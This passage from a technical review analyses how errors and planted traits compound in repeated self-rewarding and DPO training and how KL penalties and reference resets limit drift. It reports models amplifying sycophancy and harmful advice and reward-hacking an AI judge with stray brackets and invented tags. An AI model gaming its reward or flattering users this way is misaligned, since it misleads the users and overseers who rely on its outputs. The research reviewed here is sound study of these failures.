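1. The previous model writes the training data. If it rarely produces its own top answer, the data contain few examples of that answer and the fit there is poor. Leaving out logarithms of $n$ and $|\Pi|$, the share of prompts on which the new model lacks confidence is at most about $\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\big(\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}/n} + \beta\log\kappa_{t-1}\big)$.
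2. A prompt on which the new model is confident contributes about 1 to its condition number, and any other prompt contributes at most $1/c$. A small share of unconfident prompts therefore means a small condition number. Combining this with the first step gives $\kappa_t \le M + K\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}$, where $M$ is $1 + 1/c$ and $K$ shrinks as the number of samples grows.
3. The square root brings large values down fast. With $M = 3$ and $K = 2$, a condition number of 10,000 falls to at most 203 after one round, then 31, 14 and 10.5, on its way to a fixed point of 9. A start of 100 leads to the same 9.

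Once the bound is near the fixed point, each round multiplies its remaining distance by a constant factor, about one third here. In general, the factor is $K/(K+\sqrt{K^2+4M})$, which is always below one half.

The numbers in step 3 show how the recursion behaves, but they could not occur under the theorem's definitions. The constant $c$ is a minimum over every round, including round zero, so the starting model gives its top answer a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. The starting condition number $\kappa_0$ is therefore at most $1/c$. With $M = 3$, $c$ is one half, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed 2.

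Under the same constraint, the term containing $\kappa_0$ in the $T$-round bound is never larger than the floor, even after a single round, so for a given $c$ further rounds can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues also give a formula for how many rounds it takes to suppress the starting model's influence, $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$, but under their definition of $c$ it gives zero or less. Defining $c$ over the later rounds only would allow a truly bad start, but the theorem would then assume that every later model is reasonably confident on every prompt, which is most of what it is meant to prove.

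The tendency it describes is still real in the idealized loop, and a shorter calculation shows it directly.

### What the loop becomes confident about

In the paper, "optimal response" means the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. The bound does not involve true preferences, so it shows only that the model's uncertainty about that answer shrinks.

The exact solution makes the consequence plain. The loss reaches zero when $\beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ equals $\log\pi_t$ up to a constant for each prompt, which means

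$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them preserves their order, so the answer that is most probable at the start stays most probable in every later round, and its lead grows. (One equation in the paper gives the KL penalty a weight of $1/\beta$ instead of $\beta$, but the loss and the proof both lead to the power used here.)

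With two possible answers, one flawed and one sound, the log-odds of the flawed answer obey

$$L_{t+1} = \Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)L_t$$

A frozen, biased judge adds a constant to $L$ each round. This one multiplies it. Set beta to 1, so that $L$ doubles every round, and start with a model that gives the wrong answer 55% of the time:

| After round | Wrong answer | Condition number for this prompt |
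|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 1.82 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 83.3% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.002 |

This run's condition number improves every round and ends almost perfect, but the error in its answers compounds, growing by 5 percentage points in the first round and by another 40 over the next four.

A beta of 1 is also much larger than the theorem allows, since the theorem requires beta to be of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ or smaller. With 10,000 prompts per round, beta would be around 0.01 and the power around 101. A single exact round would then raise the probability of the wrong answer from 55% to nearly 100%. Later rounds could add almost nothing, so the error would count as one that the model learns in full in one round and then keeps.

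The same arithmetic can also shrink an error. If the model initially gives the wrong answer 45% of the time, five rounds at a beta of 1 reduce that to 0.2%. The case for fading errors is sound in this respect, because a self-labeled loop of this kind removes errors that the model makes less often than it gives the right answer.

Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference and only bring the model into line with its own confident outputs. But they also present the process as a safeguard against a flawed starting model amplifying its biases. The exact update amplifies a bias that already shows in the model's top answer.

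A model that is right more often than wrong can still get worse, because the reward applies to the complete answer, including its wording. A mistake that is always worded the same way can therefore beat correct answers that are worded differently each time. Suppose a model reaches the right conclusion 60% of the time, in three different wordings at 20% each, and the wrong one 40% of the time, always in the same words. With beta at 1, the wrong conclusion rises to 57% after one round, 84% after two and 99% after three.

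This setting also has no label noise, because the model computes its own log-probabilities exactly and so the labels always agree with the reward. The analysis does address sampling error, the inaccuracy that comes from training on $n$ examples instead of infinitely many, and it gives some reason to think that this error need not compound. This is useful, but sampling error is rarely why people worry about self-rewarding models.

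The proof covers a finite set of models that contains the exact solution, and it extends to a simple linear class. Fu and colleagues leave transformers, the architecture of actual language models, as an open problem. The lock-in derived here also comes from rewarding probability itself, whereas self-rewarding systems often use a richer judge. The audio model described earlier, for example, compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and a judge like that could in principle prefer an answer that the model seldom writes.

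### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the lock-in directly. They took 25 random problems from MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, and trained a separate copy of a small Qwen3 model on each for 100 passes. The reward was the average log-probability per token of the model's own answer. It differs from the theorem's reward mainly in correcting for length, and they optimized it with a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm instead of DPO.

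In 22 of the 25 cases, training did not change whether the model's greedy answer was correct, but it made the model more confident in that answer. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

The flips fit the same account. A greedy answer isn't always the one that scores highest as a whole. In the two cases that improved, the greedy answer started out wrong, but the highest-scoring of the eight sampled answers was usually correct during training. In the case that got worse, the highest-scoring sample alternated between correct and incorrect. Training followed the reward in all three cases, and in two of them the reward happened to be higher for correct answers.

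A follow-up is kinder to the optimistic view. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which its highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, one problem at a time, and watched its greedy answers to two problems it hadn't trained on. Both went from wrong to right. Entrenching an error on one prompt evidently need not spread it to others, and may even help elsewhere. But the two test problems were the same two that had improved in the first experiment, so the model's scoring already leaned toward the right answer on them. (He and colleagues also prove that rewards based on majority votes drive a model toward its initial majority answer.)

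### Traits copied from one model to the next

The second piece of evidence for this view concerns habits of behavior rather than answers to single questions. Roe and colleagues planted seven habits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and a form of misalignment that shows up as bad or harmful advice. They then ran the loop with three training methods and scored more than 1,000 models, using GPT-4o-mini to rate each answer for the trait and for coherence.

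Two of the methods are forms of imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a model answers open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the next model learns to reproduce those answers. In document fine-tuning, a model writes free-form documents from short openings, such as a headline, and the next model trains on them. This approximates, on a small scale, pretraining on a web full of machine-written text. In the main experiments with both methods, every cycle starts from a fresh copy of the initial model, so only text passes from one generation to the next.

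The document fine-tuning experiments comprised 270 runs, covering four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and three of the traits. Only 12 runs, about 4%, met the 15-point standard for amplification described earlier. Five of these were for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. With the largest model, the clearest examples of amplification appeared when each cycle trained on 30 documents. At 50 documents per cycle, the same traits held steady or declined.

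Supervised fine-tuning was just as sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew in a run that began with 24 seed examples and used 30 or 40 new ones per cycle. When the run began with 26 seed examples instead, the trait fell to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples gave steadier results, and with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle the bliss score stayed roughly level. In another series, the trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

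When a model imitates its predecessor, a trait should persist or fade. A model that learns perfectly from samples of its predecessor's output reproduces its predecessor, so the trait stays at the same level, whatever that level is. This is why the paper's title calls the process "idempotent", a mathematical term meaning that repeating an operation has no further effect. Imperfect learning loses a little of the trait each time. If each new copy picks up 80% of the previous model's trait, about a third remains after five cycles. Training on more examples per cycle brings the fraction each copy picks up closer to 100%.

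The same reasoning limits what these runs can show about label errors. Neither form of imitation involves comparing two answers, so there is no judge who could be biased, and $s$ in the earlier recursion is zero. The runs show that retraining a model on its own text usually doesn't strengthen a habit unless something selects for it. Preference labels are a form of selection, so this baseline doesn't apply to them.

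### How fragile the growth was

To test whether the cases of growth were real, Roe and colleagues repeated several of the amplifying fine-tuning runs ten times each with new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the original seeded model and changed only the later randomness, and in one of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model.

The second figure is less decisive than it looks because, as Roe and colleagues themselves point out, it is partly an artifact of a very sensitive planting step. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seeded model's score from 5%, the lowest target, to 40%, and two more examples raised it past 80%. With a new random seed, the planting often failed altogether, so the run began with no trait to amplify.

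The first figure is the fairer test, and it hides large differences between traits:

| Trait | Repeats that amplified, same seeded model |
|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 |

The growth of the lucky trait looks like a fluke, but the growth of hopelessness does not, because it recurred in most repeats. Amplification under document fine-tuning was also somewhat more robust. When Roe and colleagues changed the batch size and learning rate of amplifying runs, most of the changes led to decay, but several runs amplified again.

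Growth also tended to ruin the writing. The lucky model came to write little besides emojis, hopeless models repeated apologies in a loop, and a misaligned one came to write only short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice a model in that state long before releasing it. They illustrate the tradeoff between growth and writing quality with five selected runs.

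Sycophancy fits the pattern less well. The amplified models relied on stock phrases of praise, but their answers stayed superficially fluent even as they congratulated users for stopping medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. This counts against the deterrent argument. Roe and colleagues note that human raters may well reward agreement, so sycophancy is a more realistic example of a flaw caused by labels than overuse of lucky emojis.

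### A trait that fades from view

A later experiment suggests that scores based on a model's outputs can overstate how much a trait has faded. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to prefer owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything besides digits, spaces and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated the process for ten generations. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a preference can survive one such step, even though the data contain no mention of it.

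Vo and colleagues tested each generation on 20 questions that asked for a choice of animal. The owl-trained models named owls in every answer. One step later, the rate across three chains was 55.6%, and by the tenth generation it was 21.1%. The untreated model never named an owl in 300 answers. Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The decline then slowed, with each generation keeping about 86% of the previous generation's rate early on and 93% later. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that ten generations aren't enough to distinguish a slow decline to zero from a decline that levels off.

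Training on owl text shifts a model's internal activations in a characteristic direction, and Vo and colleagues also measured how far each later model had shifted in that direction. In one of the later layers, the tenth generation still showed about 58% of the original shift. When they removed the default system prompt, a standing instruction present throughout training, the tenth-generation models named no owls in 180 answers, yet the internal shift remained on every question. When they added those models' shifts to the activations of the untreated model, it named owls in up to 19% of its answers, still without the system prompt.

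Roe and colleagues scored only outputs, so a trait they recorded as having decayed to the original level may have left a trace in the model that another prompt or further training could bring out. Nobody has tested this for their traits. The owl study covers only one harmless preference, one model and three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues picked because the chains' first models produced a lot of usable number data. It also uses no preference labels and restarts every generation from the original model. Vo and colleagues suggest rerunning it with continual preference optimization and no restarts to see whether the trait would then grow.

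### The exception under preference training

Roe and colleagues had already run a loop of that kind with their own traits, as described in the previous section. In that loop, DPO continues from the latest checkpoint, and the newest model's answers are always preferred to the original model's. Three of the four traits they tried there grew clearly.

This growth appeared at a range of batch sizes and, unlike the growth under imitation, didn't depend on a lucky combination of settings. Coherence scores mostly held up, although in the example Roe and colleagues examined most closely, the average sentence had become very short by the fourth cycle. They consider this the most worrying of their three methods because a model can become markedly more biased and still appear to work.

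Restarting from the original model mostly prevented growth, and scores for the lucky trait and for misanthropy stayed close to the original model's. Roe and colleagues then tried to induce growth with a constant learning rate, up to 600 pairs per cycle, and learning rates up to 30 times higher. Combining a constant rate with a large dataset raised the scores somewhat, but they stopped rising after the second cycle. The highest learning rates mostly produced incoherent text.

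Continuing from the last checkpoint isn't enough by itself to make errors compound. When Roe and colleagues trained a single model on its own documents without ever restarting it, they found no significant growth. Their explanation is that imitation copies a target imperfectly, whereas the DPO pairs push the model in the same direction every cycle, toward its recent version and away from the original, so the effects accumulate without restarts.

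That direction comes from how Roe and colleagues built the pairs, in which the newer model's answer always wins, even when it is worse. A judge that tracked quality even weakly would sometimes prefer the original model's answer. The reliable growth in these runs therefore shows what happens when labels always reward the latest drift, which is a more extreme condition than a reward model with a modest bias toward lists. The reassuring half of the result has the same limitation, because the study didn't test restarts against a frozen reward model that was itself biased.

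Restarting also changes several things at once: it resets the weights, keeps the reference policy fixed, and reduces each model's total training. With 160 pairs per cycle and a batch size of two, a restarted model is never more than 80 updates away from the original, while a model that continues through six cycles has had several hundred. The previous section's algebra, which assumes training to the optimum, predicts runaway growth even with restarts, but the restarted models may not have trained long enough to show it.

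Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. This creates extra work for a developer, because a restart discards the improvements in the weights along with the distortions, and the next round's data have to restore those improvements. Keeping the latest weights and holding only the reference policy fixed would take less work, but none of their runs tried that combination.

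## The case that a reference model bounds the drift

In theory, if the reference policy stays fixed and training solves each round exactly, the result depends only on the reference policy, the judge and beta, not on the weights the round started from. A developer could therefore start each round from the latest weights and still limit how far the model drifts over repeated rounds. How much this protects against label errors depends on whether the judge changes between rounds and on how much drift the limit allows.

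### What the penalty guarantees

Leaving the reference policy unchanged earns its average reward and incurs no penalty. The exact solution must do at least as well, so its reward minus its penalty can't be lower than the reference policy's reward. Rearranging gives a limit on how far one round can move the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

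The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the gain in judged reward divided by beta. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses this bound to argue that preference training can change how a model retrieves its knowledge while leaving most of that knowledge intact. It adds that the danger comes from training far past the optimum. This can happen with DPO because, when its loss has no finite minimum, the policy stays within the bound only if training stops in time.

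The reward in this formula is the judge's, mistakes included. In the running example, a judge that overrated the flawed answer by 0.1 raised its share from 10% to 23% in one round. Judged reward rose by about 0.013, so at a beta of 0.1 the bound allows 0.13 nats, and the policy actually moved 0.07. (For the exact solution, the gain divided by beta equals the KL divergence plus the same divergence taken in the opposite direction. The two are nearly equal for small steps, so the true distance is about half the bound.)

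If the reference model and the judge both stay fixed, exact training reaches its optimum in the first round, and further rounds don't change the model. Real training often stops short of that optimum, so a flaw may still become more common over several rounds, but only up to a limit set by the first round's labels.

The ceiling limits an error but doesn't correct it. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when a judge ranks the worse of two outputs higher, the odds still shift toward that output. The reference policy only sets the starting odds.

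### A judge whose bias grows with the flaw

Some judges become more biased as the model does. A simple way to represent this is to let the judge overrate the flawed answer by $s + gL$, where $L$ is the current log-odds of the flaw and $g$ measures how much the bias rises for each unit of $L$. The two kinds of reference then give

$$\text{fixed:}\quad L_{t+1} = L_0 + \frac{s + gL_t}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{moving:}\quad L_{t+1} = L_t + \frac{s + gL_t}{\beta}$$

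Under the fixed reference, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $g/\beta$. When $g$ is smaller than beta, that distance shrinks and the loop settles. Setting $g$ to zero recovers the frozen judge, which makes four cases:

| | Constant bias ($g=0$) | Growing bias ($g>0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | $L_0 + s/\beta$ after one round, then no change | Settles at $\dfrac{L_0+s/\beta}{1-g/\beta}$ if $g<\beta$; otherwise grows without limit |
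| Moving reference | $L_0 + Ts/\beta$ after $T$ rounds | $\big(1+g/\beta\big)^T\big(L_0+s/g\big) - s/g$ after $T$ rounds |

These results are calculated from the exact solution and an assumed linear bias, and are not a published theorem. They describe growth only if the judge favors the flaw at the start, so that $s + gL_0$ is positive. If it is negative, a positive $g$ helps suppress the flaw, and the loops that would have amplified it without bound eliminate it instead.

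The settled value is easier to interpret after subtracting the starting point:

$$L_\infty - L_0 = \frac{s + gL_0}{\beta - g}$$

The total drift is the judge's initial bias divided by $\beta - g$, because the growth of the bias, $g$, offsets part of the penalty, $\beta$. The total is twice the first round's drift when $g$ is half of $\beta$, and ten times the first round's drift when $g$ is nine tenths of $\beta$.

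For an example, take a self-labeled loop that rewards an answer by its log-probability, as Fu, Wang and colleagues do. The judge's bias is then exactly $L$, so $s=0$ and $g=1$. Start with a model that gives the flawed answer 55% of the time, or $L_0 = 0.2$, and set beta to 2:

| After round | $L$, fixed reference | Flawed answers | $L$, moving reference | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 55.0% | 0.200 | 55.0% |
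| 1 | 0.300 | 57.4% | 0.300 | 57.4% |
| 2 | 0.350 | 58.7% | 0.450 | 61.1% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 59.3% | 0.675 | 66.3% |
| 5 | 0.394 | 59.7% | 1.519 | 82.0% |
| Many | 0.400 | 59.9% | no limit | 100% |

The flaw compounds a little even under the fixed reference, because it ends above its first-round level, but it stops near 60%.

That result depends on a beta of 2, but the loops described so far mostly used values between 0.01 and 0.4. At a beta of 0.1, the same self-labeled loop would multiply its log-odds by 11 each round with a moving reference, and a fixed reference would lower that factor only to about 10. The labels that Roe and colleagues used also have a $g$ of 1.

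Other judges may have a much smaller $g$. Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens, for instance, reduces $g$ to 1 divided by the answer's length. For two 200-token answers, that is 0.005, well below an ordinary beta. None of the studies of trained reward models described so far measured how the reward model's bias changes with the language model's habits, so it isn't clear whether $g$ for those reward models is above or below beta.

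If the judge's scores lie between 0 and $R$, the bias can't grow linearly forever, because the fixed reference keeps $L$ at or below $L_0 + R/\beta$, whatever $g$ is and however many rounds follow. This bound is the most general protection the penalty offers, but it is often too loose to be useful. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows the odds of a flaw to multiply by about 22,000, enough to take a flaw from 20% of answers to 99.98%.

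### Between a fixed and a moving reference

A loop can also use both kinds of reference at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution for a policy that is penalized by a weighted sum of KL divergences to several reference policies. The solution has the usual form, except that a weighted geometric mean of the references replaces the single reference. This means the references' log-odds are averaged with the same weights.

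Give the starting model a weight of $w$ and the previous round's model the remaining $1-w$. With a frozen judge, the recursion becomes

$$L_{t+1} = wL_0 + (1-w)L_t + \frac{s}{\beta}, \qquad L_\infty = L_0 + \frac{s}{w\beta}$$

The loop settles at the same point as it would with a purely fixed reference and a penalty of $w\beta$, and the moving part only slows the approach. In the earlier example, where a flaw starts at 20% and $s/\beta$ is 1, equal weights would stop it at 65%, compared with 40% under a fixed reference and no limit under a moving one. With a frozen judge, even a small weight on the starting model therefore keeps the flaw from growing without limit, although it may level off far above where it started.

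Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, built a loop of roughly this kind for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used a slowly moving reference for the main training signal and added a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. When the reference moved quickly, the model learned faster, but its divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. Trained on a reward for legible text, it earned the reward by producing plain text on flat backgrounds, without the rest of the requested scene.

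Zhu and colleagues also compare their results with earlier methods, using ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences that played no part in the training. The untrained generator scored 0.87 on it. DiffusionNFT, a method with a moving reference, reached 97% accuracy on legible text, but its ImageReward score fell to −0.81. Their own model reached 92% accuracy and kept a score of 0.87. These two methods differ in more than the reference, so Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty is a cleaner comparison. Text accuracy was 92% with the penalty and 93% without it, while ImageReward was 0.95 with it and 0.58 without it. For images, then, the penalty prevented a large drop in ImageReward and barely reduced text accuracy.

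### Reference resets

Suppose the judge is frozen, each round is optimized exactly, and the reference is reset to the latest policy after every round. Each round then reweights the policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $k$ rounds produce the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In theory, a moving reference is therefore no more dangerous than a weaker fixed penalty, as long as the number of rounds is known in advance.

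Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this equivalence and then show that real training departs from it. They trained small models to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for true preference and labeled the pairs used to train a smaller reward model, which served as the judge. They used GRPO, a training algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt and favors the better ones. In the runs with "reference resets", they replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps.

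One comparison set a run with resets and a beta of 0.3 against a run with a fixed reference and a beta of 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two had earned similar rewards from the judge, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets scored much higher on true preference. (By then it had gone through six stages, so the exact equivalent would have been 0.05. The mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because no fixed penalty they tried matched the resets.) The advantage appeared in three of four models, measured by how often the large reward model preferred their summaries to reference summaries:

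| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the judge's reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a sharp peak in judged reward is probably an error. Continuing to train after the reward levels off tends to move a policy from sharp peaks to broader ones. Late in each stage of their runs, the gradient shrank, the optimum became less sharp, and the judge's error on the policy's own answers fell. The next stage then began where the judge was more accurate.

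They also tested keeping the reference fixed and lowering beta to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. At every stage, the exact solution under this schedule is the same as under the resets. The schedule did better than a constant penalty but worse than the resets. They attribute the resets' advantage to the new reference keeping the policy near the good region it had just found. If so, moving the reference can reduce some errors that would grow under the simple recursion.

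Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the account leaves out broad, smooth errors, and a steady preference for longer answers could well be one of them. The supporting theory also assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete. The benefit of resets didn't carry over to DPO, where they lowered the win rates of both Pythia models and raised those of both Qwen models, in each case by less than two percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets have less to fix in DPO because it uses no separate reward model.

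The gain from resetting the reference model also depended on the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues ran the complete procedure three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, training a new reward model each time. In the run with the most accurate reward model, resets gave a higher win rate than a fixed reference, 42.4% against 38.5%. In the other two runs, resets gave a lower win rate, 22.3% against 25.1% and 27.1% against 27.6%. Three runs can't establish a pattern, but resets should help most when the reward model is accurate.

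### A small KL divergence can hide a large bias

Limiting KL divergence doesn't necessarily limit a flaw to a small share of answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait. Training could make every answer show it by discarding the other 80% and making each remaining answer five times as likely. The KL divergence of that change is

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.2} = \ln 5 \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

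Raising a trait from 1% of outputs to 100% requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference model. To keep a trait that starts at 20% below 40%, the limit on KL divergence would have to be about 0.1 nats.

Ordinary training moves a model much further than that. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize, using PPO with a standard KL penalty, and it ended up 9.2 nats from the reference policy. That would be enough for a trait found in one answer in 10,000 to spread to all of them. The KL divergence alone cannot rule out such a change, though nothing suggests that it happened here, and the model's win rate against human summaries rose from 25.6% to 40.2%.

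The penalty is low because KL divergence measures the total change in the distribution, and many valuable changes are also large. For example, a model has to move far from the reference model to learn to give correct answers in place of vague ones. A limit that allows such improvements also allows a bias to take over, unless the judge rewards the improvement much more than the bias.

### Rewards with heavy tails

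The one-round bound is useful only if the gain in judged reward is modest, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may not be. They model the judged reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

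The proof works by moving a tiny amount of probability onto answers with very high scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a score above $t$ under the reference model falls as $1/t^3$. A policy that gives answers scoring above 10,000 a total probability of one in a thousand raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.02 nats. If the chance fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the same shift would raise the average by about 10, with a divergence of about 10 nats.

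The resulting policy behaves normally in 99.9% of its answers, so its true quality barely changes even though its judged reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Heavy-tailed rewards cause a further problem for repeated training, because the normalizing sum $Z(x)$ is infinite at every beta, so the exact solution that the fixed-reference argument relies on doesn't exist.

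Light-tailed errors are safer. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They then tested two open reward models for heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores of the larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normally distributed. On random tokens, the evidence was ambiguous for that model and suggested light tails for the smaller one.

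They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Including the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign that these judges are vulnerable in the way the theorem describes, though the search couldn't cover every possible text. Judges that score on a limited scale, such as 1 to 10, can't have heavy-tailed errors.

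The assumption of independence has less support. Kwa and colleagues point out that true quality fell under strong optimization in earlier experiments, even though reward models seem light-tailed. They suspect that large errors tend to come with features people dislike, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards works as well as it does.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. This family of measures includes KL divergence as a limiting case and, at orders above 1, penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The optimal policy then reweights answers by a power of their reward instead of an exponential. The paper proves that, for any fixed limit on this divergence, judged reward can't inflate without bound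 if the tails are "sub-Weibull", a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws like the $1/t^3$ example.

### Answers the reference policy rarely writes

Even a judge with a limited scale can be badly wrong about answers that the reference policy seldom writes, and the KL penalty is weak exactly there, because it charges only for the logarithm of an increase in probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure the problem with a coverage coefficient:

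$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This coefficient is the average factor by which a policy has raised the probability of the answers it now writes. If a trait goes from appearing in 20% of answers to appearing in all of them, the coefficient is 5. If it starts at 0.01% instead, the coefficient is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 9.2 nats, compared with 1.6 in the first case.

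Their remedy adds a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the coefficient itself instead of its logarithm. This is a one-line change to the DPO loss that replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the exact solution under KL regularization can increase an answer's probability by a factor of about $\exp(R/\beta)$, while the new penalty limits the factor to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are about 22,000 and 11.

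Chi-squared regularization protects against rare, badly judged answers much better than against a common habit that the judge overrates, as the two-answer example shows. Suppose the judge overrates a flaw by the full scale of 1, with a fixed reference and a beta of 0.1. A flaw that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches 96% under the KL penalty and 0.9% under the combined penalty. A flaw that starts in 20% reaches nearly 100% under the KL penalty and 98% under the combined one, because it needs to become only about five times as common, and the combined penalty permits that.

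Huang and colleagues prove that their method comes within $\varepsilon$ of any comparison policy once the number of labeled pairs is about $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$. Here $\Pi$ is the policy class, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ is the coverage of that comparison policy alone, and constants depend on the reward scale. Methods like DPO need a number of pairs that depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class, and Huang and colleagues construct an example in which no choice of beta fixes this.

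The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. It therefore covers errors from having too few labels, but a systematic bias in the labels would count as part of the reward to learn. The guarantee also concerns a single stored dataset from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues observe that online training can also reduce over-optimization, because new feedback on the current model's answers improves the reward model on answers like those.

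The practical advantage of the chi-squared version over DPO is unsettled. Xu and colleagues reimplemented the method and found almost no difference on summarization, with win rates of 39.2% and 38.8%. When they trained models to continue film reviews positively, a task in which the true reward is known, DPO scored 95.0 and the chi-squared version scored 92.8.

### What a strong penalty costs

The penalty for moving away from the fixed reference limits improvements and flaws by the same formula. Suppose a skill appears in 0.1% of the starting model's answers, and the judge correctly scores answers that show it 0.5 higher. Bringing the skill to 90% of answers means raising its log-odds by 9.1, which requires a beta of about 0.055 or less. At that beta, a mistaken bonus of 0.1 for some other feature raises that feature's log-odds by 1.8, which takes it from 20% of answers to about 61%. A larger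 beta would reduce both log-odds increases by the same factor, so the penalty's value depends on how often the judge is right.

Ackermann and colleagues showed how much this can matter when they trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using two kinds of judge. One was a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other was a small AI model that saw the correct answer but could still be fooled, combined with the same format rewards. Their alternative to the KL penalty, shown in the last column of the table, discourages large gradients but leaves the policy free to move away from its starting point.

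| Model and judge | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, AI judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, AI judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points and barely reduced the larger model's. With the AI judge, training the larger model without a penalty destroyed nearly all its ability to solve the problems, and the KL penalty prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalized models add stray brackets and invented formatting tags to get favorable judgments. They didn't tune beta for these runs, so a weaker penalty might have reduced the smaller model's accuracy less.

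Developers have handled the tradeoff differently. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi K2's developers kept it. Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger anchor to the pretrained model slowed learning. They therefore weakened it for low-scoring images and kept it strong for high-scoring ones, where the model was more likely to be exploiting the judge.

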